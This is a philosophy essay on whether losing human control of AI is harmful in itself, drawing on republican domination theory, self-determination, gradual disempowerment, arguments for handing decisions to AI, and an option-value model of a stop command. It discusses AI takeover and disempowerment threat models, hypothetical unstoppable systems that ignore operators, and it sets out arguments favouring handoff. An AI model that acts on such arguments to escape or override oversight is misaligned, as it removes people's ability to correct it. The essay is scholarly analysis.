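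The argument assumes that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could soon exist. Such an AI could interfere in our choices, and because it could outwit any attempt to restrain it, nothing would force it to respect our view of our own interests. By Pettit's definition it would dominate us, and dominated people are not free. This would hold even if the AI treated us well, just as a dog with kind owners has the run of the house only for as long as they allow it.

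Sparrow then considers whether friendliness could remove the domination. A friendly AI might interfere only for our good, but so would a benevolent dictator. Or it might ask us what we want and do it, as a civil service does for a government. Sparrow sees some merit in this comparison, but says that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". This requires a government to listen to its citizens and to face a check on its power if it fails to convince them. The ultimate check is the citizens' ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

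The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI guaranteed never to want to act against us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but replies that such an AI could still hurt us if it wanted to, so we would still depend on its wishes. In Sparrow's view, we would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to hurt us. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such constraints into a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine with them would be an agent.

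The argument therefore depends heavily on whether an AI is unable to turn on people or only unwilling to. Pettit makes a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he holds that self-restraint doesn't reduce domination, and that an internal barrier does so only if it disables the powerful party in the way a deep-seated neurosis would. By this standard, an AI with a good character would still dominate people unless it was truly incapable of turning on them.

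Suppose designers permanently fix an AI's idea of human interests, so that it can neither act against that idea nor accept a new one. The AI might still ignore its operators, and people couldn't correct it. Sparrow mentions this danger, because a fixed idea of our interests could come to differ from our own. But the AI wouldn't dominate anyone, because it has no power to interfere at will. People can therefore lose control of an AI without being dominated by it.

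Sparrow concludes that anyone who believes research might produce a superintelligence should reconsider whether to do it at all. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but argues that we should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

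1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.
4. Therefore, we should not want such an AI to exist.

Luck then puts God in place of the AI. People don't control God's goodness, just as they don't control the AI's friendliness, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Luck goes through Sparrow's reasons for step 3 and finds none that applies to the AI but not to God. So anyone who accepts the argument should also hope that God does not exist.

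Luck rejects step 1 but does not dispute step 3. Luck imagines two futures. In the first, a friendly AI that cannot act against human interests helps humanity grow rich and decadent, and humanity sets out to destroy or subjugate every other civilisation. In the second, the AI can act against our interests, and it stops us. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although the AI in it dominates us, and concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. Luck compares this to parenthood, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children can't have good care and intimacy unless their parents have some dominating power over them.

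The comparison with God will not trouble people who would rather there were no God. The two futures have wider appeal, but they show only that domination can be worth accepting. The other civilisations benefit when the AI steps in, so the example doesn't show that the humans lost nothing. Gheaus wants parents to dominate their children as little as good care allows, which makes sense only if domination is a harm. Luck also accepts that people might lose freedom under a friendly AI.

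The second step is arguably the weakest. Wanting to be free gives people a reason to avoid having a master, but they want other things too, and an end to cancer might be worth some freedom. Luck revises step 1 instead, with much the same result, since the revision treats freedom as one good among several. This objection seriously weakens Sparrow's case against the research. It is much less of a problem for the claim that losing control is bad in itself, because something bad in itself, like the pain of having a tooth out, can still be worth accepting.

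### Whether a machine can be a master

Sparrow and Luck both discuss an AI with desires of its own. This matters because Pettit and most other republicans hold that only agents can dominate, so a flood or an illness can ruin someone's plans without dominating them. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022), which Hamilton summarises, that algorithms have no will and so can't dominate anyone. They think automated government could even reduce domination, because it would remove officials' discretion, along with the influence of their moods and pride. But they add that a bank that lends by algorithm may be imposing its own will through software, so customers need a way to challenge the decisions.

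Whether AI systems have wills depends on how much a will requires. Pettit sets a fairly low standard for agency, counting as an agent any system that reliably brings about some goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of those circumstances. He uses this standard, which requires neither consciousness nor feeling, to explain how a local council or a team of lifeguards can be an agent. A coding agent that finds another way to reach its goal after someone revokes its password seems to qualify. But Pettit also says that a dominating party must be aware of its power to interfere, and that awareness is harder to establish for software.

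The city's water system could fall on either side of the line. If it is an AI agent that makes plans and represents the fact that it can override its operators, it may well dominate them. If it is a set of simple control loops with a jammed stop command, it has no more will than a river. The residents have lost the same control in both cases, yet the machine is their master in only one. (People might dominate them in either case. If the supplier secretly kept a working remote control, the residents' master would be the supplier.)

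Some philosophers say that social structures, and not only agents, can dominate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where algorithms set the workload and either cut the hours of workers who fall behind or dismiss them. The workers typically have no way to contest these decisions. On the structural view, the whole arrangement can dominate the workers even if the software has no will. Pettit and Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, reply that structures only make it possible for agents to dominate people.

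If they are right, the republican argument applies only when some agent has gained the power that people lost, so it fits active loss of control better than passive loss.

### The general with the missiles

Gerald Gaus objected in 2003 that republican theorists find domination almost everywhere. Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby in the 1990s. The general never fired one, and the people within range had never heard of him. Gaus accepted that everyone was slightly less secure as a result, but thought it absurd to say that everyone was less free, or that they became freer when the general gave the missiles up. Paul Sagar makes a similar objection about the oil producers' group OPEC, which could raise prices sharply whenever it liked, since it seems odd to say that this possibility alone makes the whole world unfree.

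Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, accepts the conclusion that Gaus finds absurd, that the general made people less free because only his own good nature protected them from the missiles. Bryan narrows this conclusion by counting only interference that is intentional and threatens someone's standing as a free citizen. The interference must also be possible in something like the world as it is, and not only if human psychology were quite different. Threats that meet these conditions help to identify missing protections, which in the general's case include international tracking of old weapons and courts that can enforce the law against people like him.

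Pettit distinguishes between what is possible *for* an existing agent and the mere possibility *that* such an agent might come into being. He uses this distinction to answer a related worry, that everyone is always dominated because strangers could always band together against them. Your employer already exists and can sack you. The other passengers on your bus might form a gang and throw you off, but until they form one, no gang exists to dominate you. Likewise, a model in a laboratory that might someday gain control of the power grid is a danger, but it doesn't dominate anyone yet.

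Together, these replies mean republicans don't have to say that everyone is always equally unfree. Pettit also treats domination as a matter of degree. It depends on how easily the powerful party could interfere, how lasting its advantage is and how heavy a penalty it could impose. The general's hold over a farmer a thousand miles away was presumably slight. But if domination can be slight, it can also be a very small evil, so calling a loss of control "domination" doesn't show whether it is serious.

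Bryan's approach also assumes that people can put the missing protections in place. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) questions this assumption for superintelligence. The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform an institution by restructuring its oversight or replacing its officials. Legislators can change the mandate of even an independent central bank, for example, and occasionally do. If an AI dominates people because it is far more capable than they are, reforming institutions may not help, and an official power to override the AI does not protect people if nobody can use it. The paper concludes that Pettit's theory probably needs new work to handle such a case.

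That difficulty affects the proposed remedy more than the claim that people are dominated, since people who cannot end their domination are still under it. Their vulnerability would also have been avoidable, unlike vulnerability to bad weather, because nobody had to build the AI.

### Inferiority instead of domination

The philosopher Niko Kolodny agrees that slavery and caste are paradigms of injustice, but gives a different account of what is wrong with them. As Pettit describes Kolodny's 2023 book, people mainly object to subordination, which means ranking as another person's inferior. Subordination holds only between individual human beings, and Kolodny thinks it would be a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body such as the state. Subordination also has to register with the people involved, for example when the stronger party uses or welcomes the power, or when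 the weaker party feels afraid or grateful.

On this account, a machine could not subordinate anyone because it isn't a human being. The residents could claim to be subordinated only to other people, such as a group of engineers who could still direct the water when nobody else could.

Pettit objects that goodwill can end subordination too easily. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If he is entirely well-meaning and regrets having this power, he no longer subordinates her, even though the law hasn't changed. Nora could also end her subordination by refusing to submit to him. But Pettit thinks she has a complaint either way, as long as he has the power. A friendly AI is in much the same position as the well-meaning Torvald, so whether anything is wrong with it depends largely on which of the two concepts we use.

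Kolodny's account better explains why people might resent taking orders from a neighbour more than depending on a machine. But it cannot explain what was wrong when operators didn't know their commands had stopped working, because nobody felt or displayed anything. Kolodny also allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable even without a superior person, though less obviously so. Domination therefore seems the more useful concept for losing control of an AI, provided the AI is an agent.

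### Three kinds of disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three things that might happen to people if AI systems seized power. Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over someone. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent to that power and it serves their careers and wellbeing. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding meaningful things to do. Disenfranchisement is losing influence over the course of civilisation.

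An AI could dominate people without making them worse off. Bales distinguishes potential domination, in which an AI could control people but doesn't, from active domination, in which it does. A kindly master's power is of the first kind. Bales thinks potential domination would follow fairly clearly if AI systems became powerful enough, unless some of them set up institutions to restrain the others. Even active domination could leave people better off. An AI might direct human labour for its own purposes and pay generously. Bales would still call this domination if the AI did not exercise its power for the workers' benefit.

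Incapacitation would normally involve damage, since people who can't get food or shelter suffer, but people can be disenfranchised without any such damage. In Bales's example, humans keep the Earth and flourish there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People then have no say in most of what happens in the galaxy. Bales deliberately leaves open whether this would be bad, and even whether it counts as disempowerment.

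The galaxy is a poor test of self-determination, though, because humans have never run it and a claim to govern one's own affairs does not obviously extend to other stars. Bales briefly mentions a more useful case, in which humans and AI systems live in one society and the AI systems have most of the control. That society's schools, courts and roads would be people's own affairs. Bales suggests that the arrangement might be just once it existed, if the AI systems had moral status and outnumbered us, but adds that this would not make it desirable to create.

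### Good government by outsiders

People have long argued about whether a disenfranchised group loses anything when someone else governs it well. Defenders of empire often said that colonies were not ready to govern themselves. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. No country voted against the declaration, although nine abstained.

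Suppose an army occupies a country after a just war, sets up honest courts and good schools, and then stays permanently. Most people would say that it ought to leave, even if the schools would get slightly worse. The political philosopher Anna Stilz offers an explanation in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), where a state's right to rule depends on collective self-determination as well as on basic justice and people's claims to live where they do. On her account, people have an interest in co-authoring the institutions that govern them, so that they can see those institutions as their own. An occupier can't satisfy that interest just by governing justly.

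Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that colonialism is wrong because it denies equal and reciprocal terms of political association. On this view, rule by a machine that belongs to no people might not repeat the wrong, since no people would be refusing to deal with another as an equal. If colonialism is instead wrong because people have a stake in writing their own rules, it matters much less whether the outsider is an empire or a computer program.

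Our intuitions about the good occupier may be unreliable. Real colonial governments killed, robbed and humiliated people, and someone who objects to an imaginary empire with excellent schools may be reacting to those crimes.

It is also unclear how much any one person loses. A single voter in a large country has almost no control over the government, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing Pettit. Pettit answers with a "tough-luck test". If citizens share equally in an adequate system of control over the state, someone who ends up with a new prison behind their house can blame bad luck rather than hostile officials. A resident who wanted softer water and lost a vote on it could do the same. Under the unstoppable system, where there is no vote, she could still call the result bad luck, as she might a drought, but the test is meant for systems whose control citizens share.

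### Control given away a little at a time

A whole people can also give up control willingly, as the city did with its water. In 1933 the legislature of Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion close to bankruptcy, voted to suspend its own powers. A commission appointed by Britain governed from 1934 until 1949, when Newfoundland joined Canada after two referendums. The vote to suspend self-government was an exercise of it, and Newfoundlanders were later able to decide what should replace the commission.

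*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might give up control without ever deciding to. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people have some direct control, through voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and so have to keep them reasonably satisfied. AI could weaken both kinds of influence by doing the work instead.

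The process might begin when a company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have. As more companies do the same, wages make up less of the economy, and what ordinary people buy has less effect on what companies produce. Governments come to rely more on taxes from AI businesses than from workers, so they have less reason to please workers. Meanwhile, AI makes more of what people read and watch, which influences how they vote. Each change encourages the others, and no AI system has to deceive anybody or seek power. Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome could be effectively irreversible, and they count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe.

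They also expect bad consequences, because institutions that don't need people may stop looking after them. To test the self-determination view, we have to imagine a case where institutions still look after people, so that pensions rise, hospitals improve, and elections are held on time but change nothing.

Pettit's theory has difficulty with this case because there may be no master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses the nineteenth-century "labor republicans", whose argument fits better. They said that a worker without land or tools could refuse any particular boss but had to work for one. Similarly, a company might be able to reject any particular AI system but still need one to stay in business.

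Stilz's idea of co-authorship fits better, since a people can stop writing its own rules even if no one else takes over. But it also helps those who favour delegation. If what matters is that people can see their institutions as their own, a population that chose its AI administrators and is still happy with them may have lost very little.

That defence is weaker if the choice is permanent. John Stuart Mill argued that people cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified letting them choose. A generation that permanently hands over its government also gives up its children's freedom without their agreement. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even the first generation may not agree to the handover. Managers each decide to automate one department and voters each accept one more convenient service, without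 anyone voting on the combined effect.

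## Arguments that control matters only for its results

On the consequence view, handing control to AI is bad only because of what might result. People value a car's brakes because they prevent crashes, and have no use for them once the car is scrapped. Defenders of this view think control over AI is similar. They consider it vital while AI is dangerous, but think nobody loses anything by giving it up if the results are just as good.

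### When a dictator loses control

Whether control is good depends on who holds it. Bales distinguishes a cruel dictator's loss of control over society from the loss of democratic control, but humans lose control in both cases, and Bales's definition of disenfranchisement covers both. If an AI system took over a dictator's secret police and opened the prisons, few people would regret the loss of human control. The view that control matters only for its results easily explains this, because the dictator used control badly and the AI used it well.

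But this example shows only that some people's control lacks value. The dictator's subjects did not govern themselves before the AI arrived, so they lost no self-government. Something can also be good in itself under some conditions but not others. Self-control, for example, does not make a burglary any better. Nyholm (2022) notes in *A new control problem?* that Immanuel Kant counted self-control as part of a person's inner worth, but thought it unconditionally good only when joined to a good will.

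This reply forces anyone who thinks control matters in itself to give up objecting to the loss of human control as such. They have to say whose control was lost and why those people were entitled to it. When a company can't stop its own coding agent, its managers lose control, but the public may never have had any. Many such failures would therefore not deprive anyone of self-government.

### An AI that governs better than people do

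The same dispute arises over democracy. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, holds that a society should have whichever political system would produce the best results, judged by impartial moral principles. On this view, nobody has a basic right to a share in running the political system. Arneson supports democracy because it is likely to work best in modern conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one traditional reason to expect this is that democracies respond better to people's interests.

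In Arneson's main example, five strangers in danger high on a mountain have to rope themselves together. Three are experienced mountaineers, and the two novices demand an equal vote because the decisions affect everyone equally. The mountaineers happen to be stronger and force the novices to follow their plan. Arneson sides with the mountaineers, arguing that nobody has a right to take part in decisions if their participation makes the decisions worse and causes serious, avoidable harm to others.

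Arneson reaches the same verdict when he changes the details of the case. The danger of death might hide a weaker right to have a say, so he lowers the stakes to broken bones or an extra night in the cold. In another version, the descent lasts a lifetime, so the mountaineers' rule is no longer a brief emergency measure.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He argues that the handover should wait until the systems reliably have good intentions, reason well about ethics and have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. He thinks that by then they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up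 with rapid technological change.

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that giving up control to AI would disenfranchise humanity. He points out that we already leave most decisions to elected representatives, don't let children vote, and don't think people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. He finds it plausible that taking part in democracy is valuable only for its results, but adds that even if it matters in itself, the benefits to billions of future beings would outweigh that value. This last argument is a reason to accept the loss of control even if the loss is a harm in itself.

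Some egalitarians reply that democracy is part of what it means to live as equals. If mountaineers command novices for life, the novices rank below them, even if everyone gets down the mountain safely. Niko Kolodny's account of social equality supports this reply, which is a serious objection to rule by human experts.

Kolodny's ideal that citizens should have equal influence over political decisions provides a much weaker objection to rule by AI than to rule by other people. As Arneson explains, the ideal is met even when everyone's influence is zero. If a random process that no citizen could manipulate settled every political question, nobody would have any influence, and nobody would be anyone's inferior. An AI that no human could direct would also leave every citizen with no influence.

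In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Sean Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by whoever is most likely to make correct decisions, do not apply when the ruler is an AI. Donahue objects instead that a people under such rule would have too little opportunity to build up a record of moral achievement. For example, Britain's Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire after decades of public campaigning. If an AI ruler had abolished it a century earlier, the British would have had one less moral achievement. But few people would say that the slaves should have waited, so this kind of achievement, though it may have value, can't be worth much suffering.

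Republican philosophers object that even a perfectly kind ruler dominates people. Arneson replies with the example of a troll who lives under a bridge and could stop anyone from crossing, but is firmly disposed never to do so, as everybody knows. By Philip Pettit's definition, the troll dominates the people who cross. Yet they pass Pettit's eyeball test, since they can look the troll in the eye without fear, and the troll might well feel insulted if they bowed. The example gives good reason to doubt that the definition and the test measure the same thing. A republican could drop the test and keep the definition, but would then need another way to explain what is wrong with the crossers' position.

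### Tools, extensions and persons

Nyholm thinks the value of control depends on who is controlling whom or what. If an AI system is a mere tool, control over it is good because losing that control is risky, as the consequence view says. Even then, more control isn't always safer. Nyholm cites computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that obeys when a passenger tells it to stop in the middle of a motorway.

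Some kinds of control may be good in themselves. Nyholm's main example is self-control, which philosophers have treated as part of virtue, autonomy and dignity. Controlling an AI system could be a form of self-control if the system is an extension of its user, pursuing the user's goals and doing some of the user's thinking. A hospital or a military unit could have this kind of self-control as a group. Nyholm compares losing control of such a system to losing control of a car after drinking too much. On this account, the loss can be undignified even if nobody gets hurt.

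But it is hard to say which AI systems are mere tools. The city's water system looks like a tool when we compare it with a pump, but like an extension when we see it as carrying out the city's goals. Nyholm suggests that AI systems differ from hammers and frying pans because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. By that standard, most of the systems people worry about losing control of could be extensions. A defender of the consequence view might answer that we admire self-control mainly because people who lack it cause trouble. If the drunk driver weaves home along an empty private road, it is less clear that anything bad has happened.

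Control over a person is usually bad in itself. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons in the full moral sense, but argues that a robot that looks and behaves like a human can symbolise a person. Wanting complete control over it represents something wrong, even if the robot feels nothing. Nyholm calls this a control dilemma, because losing control of such a robot might be unsafe and keeping it might be morally objectionable. Nyholm suggests not building humanlike robots without a very strong reason, or else controlling them in a way that shows we find the control distasteful.

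The philosopher Vacek replied in 2023 that nobody wants complete control. A jealous husband may want to decide what his wife wears and whom she meets, but not how often she blinks. People want considerable control, which is often acceptable even over another person. Parents, teachers, employers and the heads of research projects all have it, within the limits of their roles. A teacher may stop a pupil from cheating but may not choose the pupil's friends. The resemblance between controlling a robot and controlling a person therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong. Nyholm would also have to show that the robot's owner is more like the jealous husband than like a reasonable employer.

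Vacek's examples fit the consequence view well, because the people in charge have control for a purpose, and that purpose limits it. The head of a research project who lost all authority over the team on the day the project ended would lose nothing worth having. But controlling employees and pupils may be acceptable partly because employees can resign and pupils grow up, whereas a robot built to obey can do neither.

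### Hanson on our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that losing control of the future to AI would be nothing new, because no generation has controlled the ones that came after it. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Hanson's paraphrase, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what a trained mind will want once it is powerful, and that an AI could achieve most of the things it might want by killing us. Hanson replies that our human descendants will also change in ways we can't predict, and that they will vastly outnumber anyone who stays as we are now. If the argument justified preventing powerful AI, he reasons, it would also justify preventing those descendants.

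Some people have told Hanson that AI is different because it might change faster, or because its desires are easier to alter. He answers that culture also changes human values quickly and makes people quite pliable. He also doubts that speed in clock time matters much compared with how much the creatures involved experience.

In 2023 Hanson went further and called AIs "literally our descendants", adding that natural selection doesn't favour people who fight their own descendants. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, quotes this passage and argues that it rests on a basic confusion. AI systems learn from human writing but carry no human genes, so they are descendants only in the sense that a pupil is descended from a teacher. Even if natural selection favoured giving way to them, that wouldn't make it good.

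Handing power to one's grandchildren also differs from losing it to a machine. When the Victorians died, their successors governed themselves. Self-determination has never meant that the dead may rule the living, so its defenders can say that nobody lost anything then, but that living people do lose something if an AI takes over their government. This answer is weaker if AI systems are themselves members of society with a claim to govern, as Hanson and Bentham's Bulldog are inclined to think.

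Losing control over the future can be harmful even if the loss is familiar. Earlier generations may have failed to control the future only because they lacked the means. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could make extremely stable institutions possible, and that these could preserve almost any set of values. People alive now might then have a lasting influence over the future that their ancestors never had.

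Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and control, asks what would follow if Hanson were right about human descendants, and human values would drift even without AI until the future was worthless by our standards. Anyone who cared about the future would then have a reason to seek more control over it, including over their own descendants. Carlsmith finds this uncomfortable, and thinks we should take seriously our civilisation's long-standing wariness of people who seek that much control.

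People also have more control over AI than parents have ever had over their children. A comment on Hanson's essay quotes Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to domestic dogs. Just as breeders decide which dogs reproduce, people decide which AI models to develop and release. Losing that power would be more like dogs going feral than children leaving home.

Hanson's argument challenges anyone who fears AI merely because its values may differ from ours, but it has little bearing on whether control is valuable in itself. Hanson also expects that people may have a long time to react to AI systems' behaviour and reward what they like. Because this is a prediction that people will keep some control, it is no reason to think that losing all of it would be harmless.

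### Giving control away on purpose

People constantly hand over control without thinking themselves harmed, as when they take a taxi, invest in a pension fund or let a surgeon operate on them. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a programmer who used to decide how to organise a project's files, but now gives the AI model Claude a general goal and accepts whatever it suggests unless a two-second look shows that the suggestion is insane. If giving up control were a harm in itself, the programmer would be harmed all day, which seems absurd.

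The programmer's consent is one explanation, but consent isn't always necessary. Many employers enrol their staff in a pension scheme automatically, and few people feel wronged by a fund manager they never chose, since they can leave the scheme. Consent isn't always enough either. Suppose a woman gives her brother legal authority over her bank account and withdraws it a year later, but he keeps managing the account. He pays every bill on time and takes nothing for himself. Most people would say he has to stop, even though she agreed at the start and her finances are in excellent order.

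Whether people can take control back seems to matter more in these cases. Those who can still have indirect control, as Nyholm says of a passenger whose chauffeur follows instructions. Most delegation is therefore not a loss of control, so the fact that it is harmless doesn't show that a real loss would be.

Patients under general anaesthetic come closer to a real loss of control, because they can't change their minds during the operation. They accept this willingly, but it lasts only a few hours and covers only the operation. The consequence view can explain both the willingness and the limits. People want to be able to take control back in case something goes wrong, and they give up that ability when keeping it would be more dangerous. The brother's case is harder to explain this way, because his sister needs no protection from him. Defenders of the view could say that we object only because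 we suspect he will eventually steal from her, and that suspicion is hard to put aside.

People can also lose the ability to take back control while keeping the formal right to do so. *Types of Handoff to AIs* imagines a group of superintelligent AI systems in 2028 that must obey a human committee but in practice make almost all the important decisions. A commenter on the post adds that a president who bases every decision on an AI's briefings may have made a "decision handoff in disguise". The programmer could end up in a similar position after forgetting how the files fit together. Neither the president nor the programmer would ever have decided to make the arrangement permanent.

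Others might choose to hand over control irreversibly. In a podcast from Forethought, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discuss whether people should be able to reverse a handover to AI, or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to hear the Sirens safely. Ulysses consented to being tied up, and few readers think his crew wronged him by ignoring his pleas to be freed. But the crew untied him once the ship was out of earshot, whereas a permanent handover to AI would never end.

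### The same results under different control

The most direct way to separate the views is to compare cases that differ only in who is in control, with all the results the same. Two cities might have equally clean water, equally good laws and equally happy residents, but people govern one and an AI that nobody can stop governs the other. On the consequence view, the two cities are equally well off.

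To set aside the risk-harm and option-value views, the two cities must have the same outcomes and face the same risks, and neither can ever have a reason to change course. Anyone who still thinks the first city has something the second lacks is treating control as valuable in itself.

But if we make the cities too similar, the difference in control disappears. Suppose the AI would have softened the water if the residents had wanted that, and would have followed all their other wishes too. Nyholm counts tracking people's wishes as one dimension of control, so these residents would already have some control over the AI. For the test to work, the AI must be one that would have ignored their wishes, so that the results match only because the residents never happened to want anything else. The question is then whether it matters that people's wishes would have changed the results, even if they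 never needed to.

Arneson points out that someone who judges political systems by their results can count people living as equals among those results. Someone could count self-government in the same way, but then it would be impossible to change who governs while holding every result fixed, and the consequence view would differ from the self-determination view only in labels. To avoid this, the test should hold fixed only results that we can describe without saying who is in control, such as health, wealth and happiness.

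If people accept all these conditions and still prefer the city that governs itself, they value control for more than its results. They could still be wrong to value it that way, or value it only a little. Some of them might choose the other city if it had slightly better hospitals.

They may also not accept the example's conditions. As with the imaginary empire that governs well, people may still expect trouble, so their preference for self-government could reflect a fear of damage that the example was meant to rule out. Such examples could also lead people to undervalue control. Arneson recognises that high stakes can hide a weak right to a say, and he offers the mountain example as an illustration rather than an argument. Similarly, people who picture the AI's city as cleaner and better run than any real one may overlook what its residents lack.

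Smaller examples reduce both problems. Suppose an AI that nobody can overrule chooses the colour of a town's park benches, and always happens to pick the one residents would have voted for. The choice endangers nobody, and no great benefit depends on it. If the residents still want to choose the colour themselves, fear of damage is a poor explanation.

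## The value of being able to change course later

People keep control over important decisions partly because they may later learn something that changes their minds. If they lose control first, they can't act on what they learn. On the option-value view, losing control is therefore a loss as soon as it happens. Economists have studied the value of keeping a choice open since the 1960s, mostly in connection with parks, forests and factories, and their methods carry over to AI fairly easily.

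### Hospitals and wild land

Some services are worth something even to people who never use them. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, gave national parks, hospitals and urban transit as examples. A healthy woman may never need the hospital down the road, but she would probably pay a little to keep it open in case she does. Economists call that sum its option value. A private owner can't easily charge her for it, so the hospital might close even though it is worth more than it costs, and reopening it might be impossible. Weisbrod concluded that public subsidies for such services can make sense. An AI's off switch is similar, since people seldom use it and may struggle to restore it once it is gone.

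The economist Richard Zeckhauser disagreed in part. In *Resource allocation with probabilistic individual preferences*, he considers a consumer who will have to pay the full amount that a service is worth to her. She gains nothing by buying it, so her option value is zero. Similarly, if the supplier of the city's water system charged exactly as much for an emergency stop as it would save, the stop command would be worth nothing to the city, because an option is valuable only if its owner might gain by using it.

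A different kind of option value concerns choices that nobody can undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article that year, asked when to build on wild land if its future value is uncertain. A government that waits can still build later, but one that builds can't get the wild land back. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation. A planner who expects to learn nothing works out the average benefit of each course and picks the better one. A planner who expects to learn the truth before deciding can pick the better course in each possible future. Choosing with this knowledge never does worse on average, and the difference is the quasi-option value:

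quasi-option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and max is the larger of two benefits. The result holds whether or not the decision-maker dislikes risk. Fisher contrasts it with the older concept of option value, which depends on attitudes to risk and can be negative.

Fisher mainly argues that flexibility and learning are valuable only together. There is no reason to postpone a decision if you will know no more later, and new information is useless if you can no longer act on it. The OECD likewise says that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

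Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some conclusions change when planners can develop a little at a time. So the theory supports firmer conclusions about a city that hands control of its whole water supply to AI at once than about a company that automates one department a year. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open applies more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail for people who are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later.

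### What the stop command is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that running the city's water supply by hand is worth 4 a year. The AI system is worth 10 a year if it stays good and −50 if it turns bad, which has a probability of 0.1.

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of working well, which is worth 10, and a 10% chance of failing, which is worth −50, while manual running is worth 4. Operators who can't stop the AI can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 on average. Operators who find out in time that it is failing and can stop it will go back to manual running, so they can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The power to stop is therefore worth 5.4. Each time it is used, it replaces a result of −50 with one of 4, a gain of 54, so with these payoffs it is worth 54 times the probability of failure.

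In this case, the operators can return to manual running at any time, but nobody can tell that the AI has turned bad until it is too late. Manual running and the AI are both worth 4 on average, so being able to stop adds no value.

Real operators would be somewhere in between. Suppose they catch half of all failures and wrongly stop a good system 5% of the time. On average, they gain 2.7 from catching failures and lose 0.27 from false alarms, so the power to stop is worth 2.43.

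| The operators' position | Expected value a year | Value of the power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot stop the AI | 4 | none |
| Can stop it, but learn nothing in time | 4 | 0 |
| Can stop it, catch half the failures and raise some false alarms | 6.43 | 2.43 |
| Can stop it and always learn the truth in time | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Unlike Fisher's planner, these fallible operators can lose by having a choice. If the probability of failure were below about 1.1%, their false alarms would lose the city more than it gained from the failures they caught, so it would be better off if they never used the stop command.

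Oversight also costs money. If it costs 1 a year, perfect oversight pays for itself only if the probability of failure is above about 1.9%, and oversight by the fallible operators only if it is above about 4.8%. Both thresholds depend on how bad a failure would be. If a bad system were worth −500 instead of −50, the threshold for perfect oversight would be about 0.2%.

When failure is more likely, being able to stop the system helps even operators who learn nothing. If the probability of failure is 0.2, the unstoppable system is worth −2 on average. Operators who could stop it would do so at once and get 4, a gain of 6. If they could also learn the truth in time, they would stop it only if it turned bad and could expect 8.8, a further gain of 4.8. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) similarly distinguishes the value of learning while an option remains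 open from the net value of keeping it open.

### A loss before anything goes wrong

In the original example, the city loses 5.4 in expected value as soon as the stop command fails, even if the AI then runs perfectly, because the city has lost a valuable protection. Similarly, if an insurer secretly canceled your home insurance in January and restored it in December, you would want that year's premium back even if the house never caught fire.

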